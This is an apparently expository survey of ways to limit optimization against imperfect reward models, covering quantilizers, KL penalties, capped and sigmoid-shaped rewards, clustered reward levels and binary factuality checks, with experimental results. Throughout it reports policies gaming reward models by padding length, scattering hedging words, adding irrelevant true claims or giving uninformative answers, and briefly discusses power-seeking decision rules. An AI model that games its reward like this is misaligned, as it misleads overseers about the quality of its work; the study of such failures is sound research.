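With the weakest reward model, the new rule prevented the damage but brought no clear gain, since the 0.9% improvement was about as large as its margin of error. With the two strongest, selecting the highest score did no visible harm, so the new rule had little to fix. The comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because the researchers tuned its strength but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

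### Why a KL penalty gives a weaker limit

The KL penalty used in training sets no such limit on single responses. KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so it can stay small while a few rare ones become enormously more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this matters when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

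Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t², and that very high scores come from errors. Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. If a new policy produces them once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before, they become 10 million times more likely and raise the average score by at least 10. The new policy's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.00015. With higher values of t, the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero and the true value of the responses hardly changes. A 1% quantilizer could make the same responses at most 100 times more likely, even though its KL divergence is much larger, about 4.6 (ln 100).

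However, a quantilizer's bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also analyse choosing at random among responses that score above a threshold. This is a satisficer's rule, and it closely resembles a quantilizer's. If the scoring errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of the chosen responses falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because nearly every extreme score is due to error. If the errors instead have very thin tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

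The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The researchers also searched for token sequences that one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. Giving the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence but less than 0.03 to the average reward. The failure therefore seems unlikely for those models, though later reward models may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues also note that training would not necessarily find the worst policies that a KL penalty allows. Their proof shows that the penalty cannot guarantee a good result, so the penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked.

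### Repeated choices

The quantilizer's bound covers a single choice, and it weakens quickly when a system makes many. A program that writes a 100-word message one word at a time, drawing each word from the top half of its options, could make a particular message 2^100 times more likely. The bound can also weaken across rounds of training. If a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-10 responses and does this three times, some responses could become 1,000 times more likely than at the start.

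One remedy is to quantilize over complete plans. Suppose a system makes two choices, each with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it draws from the top 2% each time, its average total is 1.98, but some pairs of actions become 2,500 times likelier. If it ranks whole pairs by their total and draws from the top 2% of pairs, no pair becomes more than 50 times likelier, and the average total falls only to 1.87. The loss grows with the number of choices, because the same q applies to the whole plan.

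Separate draws are safer if the total harm is just the sum of the harm each action does on its own. The total expected harm then stays within 1/q times the base total, however many independent choices the system makes. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose actions affect the situations it faces later. If its designer ensures that it spends at most 1/q times as long in any situation as the trusted policy would, the total harm from being in harmful situations stays within the same limit. Neither version protects against harm that comes from a combination of steps, such as a dangerous message made of harmless words.

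### Problems with the base distribution

If 1 in 50 base actions is disastrous, a 1% quantilizer may choose a disastrous action every time. A distribution learned from people can also be wrong about rare actions. If people take a harmful action once in a million decisions but the learned distribution gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a 1% quantilizer might take it 10% of the time.

A very safe base distribution may be too weak to be useful. If only one in a billion human plans would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably, and the bound allows up to a billion times the expected harm of the base distribution. Taylor suggests relaxing the limit by requiring low impact only in a chosen domain, but the designer must then know which domain to protect. Quantilizers suit tasks that people can already do fairly well, where a modest improvement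 is useful.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a different objection by proving that many decision rules, including quantilizers, tend to favour power-seeking outcomes for most of the goals a designer might give them. But its quantilizer draws from a base distribution in which every outcome is equally likely, whereas Taylor's proposal depends on one that makes such behaviour rare. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. MIRI gives the same answer to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Both answers depend on q being large compared with how often the base distribution produces such actions.

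### Aspirations instead of a random draw

Aspiration-based agents also avoid maximizing, but they do not rely on a random draw for safety. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes one version, in which the designer gives the agent a model of its environment, several measures of the outcome and a set of acceptable values for their totals. The agent chooses actions so that the expected totals fall within that set. It uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the actions that would achieve this. It never combines the measures into a single score.

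The delivery company could set daily targets of 90 to 110 parcels delivered and 15 to 20 litres of fuel used. An agent that expects to deliver 100 parcels has no reason to aim for 200, even if it could deliver that many. A quantilizer, by contrast, ranks actions by a single number, so the company would first have to decide how many parcels a litre of fuel is worth.

The targets apply only to averages, so an agent that delivers nothing on half its days and 200 parcels on the others also meets the target for parcels. The safety criteria have to rule this out, for example by penalising large variations. They also have to cover any other harm that the measures leave out, so the designer must think of each one in advance. A quantilizer limits even harms that nobody has thought of, if they are rare in the base distribution.

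## Capping the score of a learned reward model

A quantilizer limits how far an AI system can move from a trusted distribution. Developers can also cap the system's reward, so that above some level a higher score from the reward model adds little or no reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this among the ways to stop strong optimization from magnifying small errors in a proxy. Capping helps only if very high scores are more misleading than ordinary ones.

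### Why very high scores are the least trustworthy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how misleading a learned reward model's scores become when a language model is trained to raise them. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its "gold" scores counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and then trained language models to score well on the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

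Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under best-of-N sampling, the gold score is about

d · (a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back at its starting level when d = 5. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with b·log d in place of b·d. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so the gold score fell more slowly.

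Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error, only one of which justifies a cap. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, a response that scores 4 points above the mean is on average only 2 points better, and one that scores 6 points above is 3 points better. The scores exaggerate the differences in quality, but a higher score still predicts a better response, so a cap would only lose information.

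The other kind appears when training produces responses unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's data, it may score a very long answer highly even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the fall in the gold score.

Lambert's course slides on training with human feedback also describe runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that image generators' scores keep rising late in training as their pictures develop visual flaws and oversaturated colours.

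Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the peak gold score only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their explanation is that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. In the most favourable version of their theoretical model, true quality can improve by at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000.

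### Clipped rewards in Atari games

DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari games in 2015, had earlier clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. It did this because scores differ enormously between games, and clipping let the same training settings work for all of them. The purpose was unrelated to preventing reward gaming.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out what this hid. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn up to 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1. Two 10-point rewards therefore counted for twice as much as the ghost, and the program learned to score often even where it could have scored more.

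*Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that reward clipping suits the design of many Atari games, so the results were usually good. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that clipping can produce worse policies in tasks it suits less well. Clipping made learning easier, but it removed no harmful incentive, because the developers wanted a high game score.

Van Hasselt and colleagues' method, Pop-Art, gets that benefit without clipping. It rescales the values that the network learns to predict and converts them back afterwards, so eating a ghost still counts for more than a small reward. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that later Atari programs mostly compressed the values instead.

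### A ceiling and a sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of limiting a language model's reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They first trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of response comparisons. They also used this data to train a reward model, which picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the language model's score from the reward model.

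The simplest limit tested was a ceiling, min(r, 5), where r is the reward model's score. A response that scores 9 gets the same reward as one that scores 5. Lowering the ceiling reduced proxy scores but improved the responses. Making the KL penalty ten times as large also did both.

The design they prefer compares r with r_ref, the score of a response that the starting model gave to the same prompt:

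reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

This S-shaped function is called a sigmoid. Here it equals the probability, according to the reward model, that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference response.

| Points above the reference response | Reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), another AI model compared each policy's responses with the starting model's. The win rates below correct for response length. In the formulas, σ is the sigmoid, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. These and the minimum and maximum are running values, updated during training.

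| Reward used in training | Formula | Win rate | Average length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 50% | 1.0 |
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardized | (r − μ)/s | 0.0% | 3.5 |
| Clipped | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile of reference scores) | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Min-max | (r − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) | 67.0% | 1.3 |
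| Centred sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1.3 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had become almost useless. In a related run with unshaped rewards, when a user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compared, the policy described beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices. The log-sigmoid result is less bad than it looks, because its win rate was 53.8% without the length correction.

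The AI judge is itself a proxy, so two of the researchers also judged 200 responses from a later experiment with the centred sigmoid. One preferred the trained policy 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from that experiment's AI judge.

The table compares policies at the end of the epoch, when some had long been deteriorating. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid only slightly improves the best policy reached during training. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so a developer loses less by stopping training at a slightly wrong moment.

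### Why some bounds failed

Fu and colleagues do not explain why clipping to one standard deviation failed, but a likely reason is that the cap rose with the policy's average score. If scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the cap is at 1. If training raises the average to 6 and the standard deviation stays the same, the cap is at 7. If gaming begins at a score of 5, the cap blocks it early in training but permits it later. The centred sigmoid avoids this because its centre depends on the starting model's responses, which don't change during training.

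The cap also has to be adjusted for each prompt, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A score of 5 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. When Fu and colleagues applied the sigmoid to r without subtracting r_ref, the results were much worse. If the reference response scores 4, the uncentred sigmoid is already at 0.98 and is about 14 times flatter than at zero. The policy then gains little reward by improving, even where the scores are still reliable. A single reference response per prompt was enough to fix this.

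They also tested a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right. It has the same upper limit of 1, but it gives almost no reward for the first improvements and then rises sharply around 3 points above the reference. The policy learned slowly at first and gamed the reward later.

The success of min-max rescaling is harder to explain with a cap, because the reward keeps rising with the score. Like standardizing, min-max rescaling only shifts and rescales the scores, but it divides by their whole range, which among thousands of scores is usually at least six times the standard deviation. Each point of score therefore adds much less reward, and the KL penalty matters more in comparison. This is ordinary compression, like giving half a unit of reward per point, and it only postponed the problem. In a second epoch of training, the min-max policy's win rate declined, while the centred sigmoid policy's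 stayed high.

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a very bad response can still receive a large negative reward. It also starts to level off at a higher score than the centred sigmoid, since its reference point is the 85th percentile. Either difference could explain why it did worse.

### A weaker incentive or a steadier estimate?

A bounded reward might work because it weakens the incentive to game the reward model, or because it makes learning steadier, as in Atari. PPO uses a critic, a network that learns to predict how much reward a response will earn, and reinforces responses that earn more than predicted. The critic learns by reducing the square of its error, so a few huge rewards can make its predictions erratic.

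Fu and colleagues found that the critic's errors were much steadier with the sigmoid. They also prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict. But at their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain the improvement.

Clearer evidence comes from a larger model, Gemma2-9B, trained with PPO on a different dataset. With unshaped rewards, the proxy score rose at first while the responses got no better, which is gaming. Then the proxy score collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. Gaming alone would have kept the score high, so the collapse suggests that training had broken down. Training stayed stable when the sigmoid was applied to the rewards.

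Steadier learning is probably not the whole explanation, though. Standardized rewards also stay on a roughly constant scale, but the policy trained on them failed completely.

Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO, which has no critic, so the sigmoid would make no difference there if its only benefit were a steadier critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with unshaped rewards fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy score kept rising. With the sigmoid, the win rate fell only to about 62%. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward led to sustained gaming, and the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. With 256 test prompts, chance could easily explain the 3-point gap on Qwen, but it is a less likely explanation for the 10-point gap on Llama.

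They take the smaller effect under GRPO as evidence that the critic matters. But GRPO also undoes much of the compression. When one gamed response scores above a group of otherwise equal scores, dividing by the spread cancels the sigmoid's effect, just as it cancelled the halving of scores in the earlier padding example.

The sigmoid still helps when the scores are more spread out. If five responses score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 points above the reference, it lowers the top response's advantage from +1.87 to +1.03 and raises the next one's from +0.07 to +0.77. Under both explanations, the effect should therefore be smaller with GRPO, so the result is only weak evidence about which matters more. The partial improvement on Llama3.1-8B suggests, though, that the weaker incentive has some effect of its own.

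A better test would leave PPO's rewards unshaped and stabilize the critic with a method such as Pop-Art. If the policy still exploited the reward model, a more stable critic would not be enough to prevent that exploitation.

### How much incentive the sigmoid leaves

The ceiling discards the differences between high scores, but the sigmoid only compresses them, so it never quite removes the incentive to game.

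The remaining incentive can be large. Fu and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.005. Under the sigmoid, a response 6 points above the reference gets a reward 0.045 higher than one 3 points above it. If training ran until the reward and the penalty balanced, this difference would multiply the starting policy's odds of producing the higher-scoring response rather than the other by e⁹, or about 8,000. A ceiling below both scores would leave those odds unchanged. The sigmoid protects the policy mainly by slowing its progress towards very high scores, which fits Fu and colleagues' description of it as delaying reward hacking.

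They also checked when the reward model's estimated preference stopped matching the judge's verdicts. The match weakened above about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, the policy can still gain another 0.2 under the sigmoid, which is 40% of its maximum gain over its starting level. Capping the score at that point would remove the incentive to push it higher, but a developer could find the right cap only by comparing scores with real judgments.

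### Ceilings on separate parts of a reward

Developers often combine several rewards, each covering one aspect of quality, and these may stop being useful at different levels. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) by training GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent. The researchers used a set of other automatic measures as a stand-in for true quality.

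The paper defines a reward's proxy point as the level at which more of that reward starts to lower true quality. During training, the method raises each reward's weight while the policy's average reward is below the proxy point and lowers it once the average is above. In the best-performing version, the weight can become negative, which penalizes the policy for overshooting. The policy is also trained to stay close to the starting model.

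This version achieved higher quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. Setting the targets 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high allowed the model to game the rewards. The two rewards also affected each other, so the best pair of targets differed from the levels found by testing each reward alone. A method with a more literal ceiling, which maximized both rewards while keeping them below their proxy points, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

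The targets apply only to averages, as they do for aspiration-based agents. A policy that scores 10 on half its responses and 0 on the rest would meet a target of 5, but capping each score with min(r, 5) would lower its average to 2.5.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model. It measures the proxy point several times against a gold model and uses the most conservative result. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting the reward into a clean part and a part that comes from gaming, and capping only the second. This would spare good responses from the cap if the split is accurate.

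Developers can also try to correct the scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes retraining the reward model to give lower scores to responses that a policy finds by searching for high scores, while still fitting the human comparisons. Another option is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well above the sigmoid's 62% under GRPO. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality rises and then falls in a similar way under methods of this kind. These methods also have no explicit score to cap.

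### What a cap costs

An excellent response gets little more reward than a good one. Under the centred sigmoid, the first 3 points above the reference add 0.45 to the reward and the next 3 add 0.045. If the scores are accurate over that whole range, the second improvement is as large as the first, but the policy has a tenth of the incentive to make it, or none if it lies above a hard ceiling.

Fu and colleagues' experiments are poorly suited to detecting this loss. They used everyday prompts and compared each policy with its own starting model, so a policy could win most comparisons without giving excellent answers. They did not test reasoning tasks, where a rare, very good answer may be worth far more than an adequate one.

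The sigmoid also changes which responses are worth improving. Suppose one policy scores 2 points above the reference on each of two prompts, and another scores 0 points above it on one and 6 on the other. The second policy has a higher average score (3 against 2) but a lower average reward (0.75 against 0.88). The sigmoid therefore favors consistent policies, which may suit a chatbot better than a system that searches for new ideas.

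The sigmoid is as flat 5 points below the reference as it is 5 points above, so a policy that scores far below the reference on some kind of prompt also gains little from small improvements there.

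## Rounding rewards to a few levels

GRPO divides by the spread of each group's scores, so it can enlarge the small differences that a sigmoid cap leaves between high scores. Developers can prevent this by rounding scores to a few levels, so that similar responses get the same score.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0.981, 0.982, 0.983 and 0.984. GRPO rescales these to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same values it would produce from scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the reward model is accurate only to within 0.01, the original scores are almost no help in telling which response is best, yet they change the policy as much as scores that range from terrible to excellent. Rounding to two decimal places makes all four scores 0.98, so the group has no effect on the policy.

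*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. The higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is 5 points or 0.001. College football's win-only ratings also ignored margins, but a team that won by one point had still won, while a response that leads by 0.001 may not be better.

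A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the spread. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the scores came from a learned reward model. The change made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. Without the division, a gap of 0.001 between scores hardly affects training, but a large, meaningless gap still has its full effect.

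### Why a good ranking is not enough

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. The usual benchmarks mostly miss this because they ask whether the model scores a better response above a worse one. The researchers propose two separate measures. Let u be a response's true quality, which takes only a few values, r its score, and ε a gap small enough to count as a tie. Then

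discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b)),

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles events. With ties set at 3 points, Skywork V1, a popular reward model, had a discriminative ability of 83% but a specificity of only 25%.

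The table shows what GRPO would do with a group of four of these answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 score | GRPO result from the scores | GRPO result from right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | +1.01 | +0.58 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | −0.77 | +0.58 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | −1.20 | −1.73 |

The reward model ranks all three correct answers above the wrong one, but training on its scores still makes the correct answer "Cabal" less likely, because the gap between the scores for Djokovic and Cabal is four times the gap between those for Cabal and Sock.

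This can happen even to a reward model that never ranks a bad response above a good one. In the researchers' simplest model, each step in quality is worth one point and the score's error is always less than half a point. Bad responses then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. In a group where every response is good, the scores differ only because of the errors, and GRPO trains on those errors at full strength. Such groups become more common as the policy improves.

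A reward model's errors often depend on something the policy can learn, such as length or tone, so they don't cancel out over many groups as random errors largely would.

Ignoring small gaps helps only partly. If the errors are spread evenly, the best tolerance in this model is two thirds of a point, which gives a discriminative ability of 78% and a specificity of 89%. A single cut at 0.5 achieves 100% on both. But the cut has to be in the right place, because a cut at 1.0 would separate half of the pairs of equally good responses and fail to separate half of the pairs with one good and one bad response.

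Rounding also can't correct a wrong ranking. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles with Cabal, scored −19.3, below Sock's −18.8, so no cutoff separates all the Wimbledon winners from Sock.

### Grouping scores that may be equal

In practice nobody knows where the levels of quality begin and end. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of responses.

The method first measures how uncertain each score is by computing it four times, each time with a random 2% of the reward model's internal units switched off. If the four results vary a lot, the score is unreliable. For each pair of responses, the method then calculates the probability that their true scores lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other. It puts responses on the same level only if this probability exceeds a set minimum for every pair on that level. It then numbers the levels in order and uses these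 numbers as the rewards.

For Skywork V1, the distance was 10 points and the minimum probability was 80%. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 3 and their means are 4 points apart, the probability that they fall within 10 points of each other is 92%, so the responses can share a level. If the means are 8 points apart, the probability drops to 68%, which is too low for the responses to share a level.

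Some close scores still end up on different levels. Suppose three responses score 0, 4 and 8 with the same uncertainty. The middle one can share a level with either of the others, but all three cannot share one. Whichever way the algorithm divides them, two responses only 4 points apart receive different rewards. Thresholds usually have this problem, but these depend on the other responses in the group, so the policy has no fixed score to optimize toward.

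The researchers tested the method on part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, using prompts with several correct answers. They compared it with the original scores and with a crude split at the median. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in per cent.

| Reward model | Original scores | Clustered levels | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 | 67.6 / 60.4 |
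| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 85.4 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 58.7 |

The median split loses about a third of the reward model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones, because it always divides a group in half, however many of the responses are good. If six of eight responses are correct, two correct ones land in the lower half with the two wrong ones, and the split separates only 8 of the 12 pairs of one correct and one wrong response.

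Clustering causes a much smaller loss on this measure, but a larger loss on a stricter one, the share of prompts on which every correct response outscores every incorrect one. With clustering, that share fell from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the scores are used in training, which the benchmark cannot measure.

### Training on clustered scores

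To test whether clustering prevents gaming, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of the response pairs they trained it on, one response followed the user's instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, the responses were equally correct, but the preferred one contained hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

They then used this reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. With the original scores, the policy got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it learned to hedge. Given a riddle, it eventually scattered "possibly" throughout its answer. With clustered scores, it hedged less and stayed good at the task.

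Clipping the most extreme 20% of the scores worked well when only 10% of the training pairs favoured hedging, but failed badly when 20% did. A likely reason is that correct and incorrect responses differed most at the extremes, so clipping weakened the reward for being correct more than the reward for hedging. Hedging was also rewarded among ordinary scores, which clipping doesn't change.

The main experiment used the four reward models as they were. The researchers trained the same language model on 60,000 prompts, half from real conversations and half from sets of maths problems and precise instructions. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs for each combination. They tested the trained models on three benchmarks, which makes 24 comparisons between original and clustered scores. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation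 in 10 of them, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties.

These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2% before training. The ranges are standard deviations across runs.

| Reward model | KL weight | Original scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
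| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Some of the comparisons counted as level were not very close. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, one clustered run broke down and the average fell by 18 points, but the comparison still counts as level because results varied so widely between runs. Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, whose original scores produced very poor policies, and changed little with the better reward models. On this benchmark, it mostly limited the damage from a bad reward model. Even with clustering, the policy ended below its starting score with GRM at the weaker penalty and with ArmoRM at both penalties.

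A difference of one standard deviation across three runs is weak evidence in any single comparison. But if clustering had no effect, chance should have produced about as many clear losses as clear gains, and there were no clear losses. This evidence is weaker than 24 independent tests would provide, because the three benchmarks tested the same trained models.

Scoring each response several times slowed training from an average of 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute, which adds about 15% to the running time. Taking more than four samples of each score did not improve the results. All the training runs used GRPO on one language model. The researchers do not report a comparison with a version of GRPO that skips the division by the spread, which would need no extra computation.

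### One point for an answer without contradictions

Developers can also ask for a coarse judgment from the start. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact.

Each training prompt came with up to ten relevant web pages, collected in advance. During training, a program picked out the passages closest to the policy's response, and a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the response against them. The response earned 1 point if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" also earned full credit.

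They compared it with VeriScore, a continuous score that gives the share of a response's individual claims that the retrieved passages support. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge rates answers to users' general requests.

| Model and measure | Before training | Binary reward | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
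| Qwen3-8B: false claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B: false claims in long answers | 66.2% | 37.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B: AlpacaEval | 41.7 | 43.0 | 38.4 |

On the larger model, both rewards made answers much more accurate, and the binary one was only 3 points ahead. The answers differed more clearly in quality, as the policy trained on the continuous score had learned to raise it with true but irrelevant statements and generalities that were hard to get wrong.

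For example, a response that makes four claims, three of them correct, scores 75%. If the policy adds four true statements that nobody asked for, the score rises to 88% even though the error remains. Under the binary rule, both versions get zero, and only removing or correcting the false claim earns the point.

The binary rule creates a different incentive, to make fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, a response with 30 claims is free of errors 4% of the time, and one with 10 claims is free of errors 35% of the time. The policy did make fewer claims, but it mostly cut incorrect ones. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

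That result depended on the KL penalty. When Chen and colleagues set its weight to 0.001 in a separate test, the policy learned to earn the point with very short, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The paper also lists 0.001 as the weight for the main Qwen3-8B run, which did not have this problem, so the safe value may depend on the model, or one of the reported weights may be wrong. In either case, the binary reward gives no credit for being informative, and the policy stays informative because the penalty keeps it close to a model that already was.

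Other tests show that two levels alone were not enough. Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward by giving 1 point for any score above 50%, and the quality of the answers still fell. They also had the same checker rate each response from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. The reward worked only when it had two levels and was based on checking the whole response for contradictions.

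The binary VeriScore may have failed because of where its cutoff was set. A response with 3 correct claims out of 8 scores 38%, and adding three irrelevant truths raises it to 55%, so padding still earns the point. If the cutoff were 100%, no amount of padding could make up for a false claim. Chen and colleagues did not test that version, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from requiring a perfect score and how much from how the checker looked for errors.

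The binary check was also two to four times as fast as VeriScore because it processed each response once instead of checking every claim separately.

### Rounding the result of a comparison

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared discrete and continuous rewards more directly while training a chatbot for emotional conversations. Their reward model, based on WorldPM, estimated the probability that a response was better than a reference answer. In some runs they used this probability as the reward, much like the centred sigmoid of Fu and colleagues. In others, the reward depended only on whether the response won or lost against the reference.

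When the policy was trained on the reward model's plain scores, without a reference answer, it began to game the reward after about 3,000 training samples by writing longer and longer responses. Comparing each response with a reference answer delayed this to about 4,000 samples. Rewarding only wins and losses, instead of the probability of winning, also delayed the gaming.

Rounding could not remove the reward model's preference for long responses. If extra length turns a loss into a win, the response earns the full point. Extra length stops increasing the reward only when the response would have won anyway. By then the policy may already have learned to write very long responses.

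Zhang and colleagues prevented more of the gaming with a different kind of judge, a language model trained to reason in writing before choosing between a response and the reference. With this judge, the reward grew steadily and response length did not jump suddenly. Yet the judge had picked the better response in only 93% of test pairs, compared with 98% for the WorldPM model. As with the Wimbledon answers, a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs did not show how well it would work in training.

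### When ties stop learning

A tie is harmless if the responses are equally good, but otherwise it wastes information. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on the author's own training runs, treats ties as one of the main reasons training with binary rewards stalls.

GRPO learns from a binary reward only when a group contains both successes and failures. With eight independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance that all eight get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

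| Success rate on the prompt | Chance that all eight attempts tie |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

A policy learns nothing from the hardest prompts, and as it improves, it also stops learning from the easier ones because it has mastered them. The average reward levels off, and a developer may conclude that the model has reached its limit when it has only run out of training signal. In one of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model practised hard competition maths, and about 70% of the training steps had no effect because every attempt in them failed. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

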